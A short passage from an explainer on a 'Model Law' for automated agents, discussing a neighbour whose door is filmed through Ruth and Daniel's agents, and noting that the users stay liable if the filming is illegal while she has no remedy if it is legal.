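The neighbour across the hall has no contract to enforce or cancel. Under the Model Law, using an automated system doesn't by itself excuse anyone from the consequences of breaking the law, so if filming her door is illegal, Ruth and Daniel can't escape responsibility by blaming their agents. But the Model Law gives her no remedy if the filming is legal, even if it is unfair to her.
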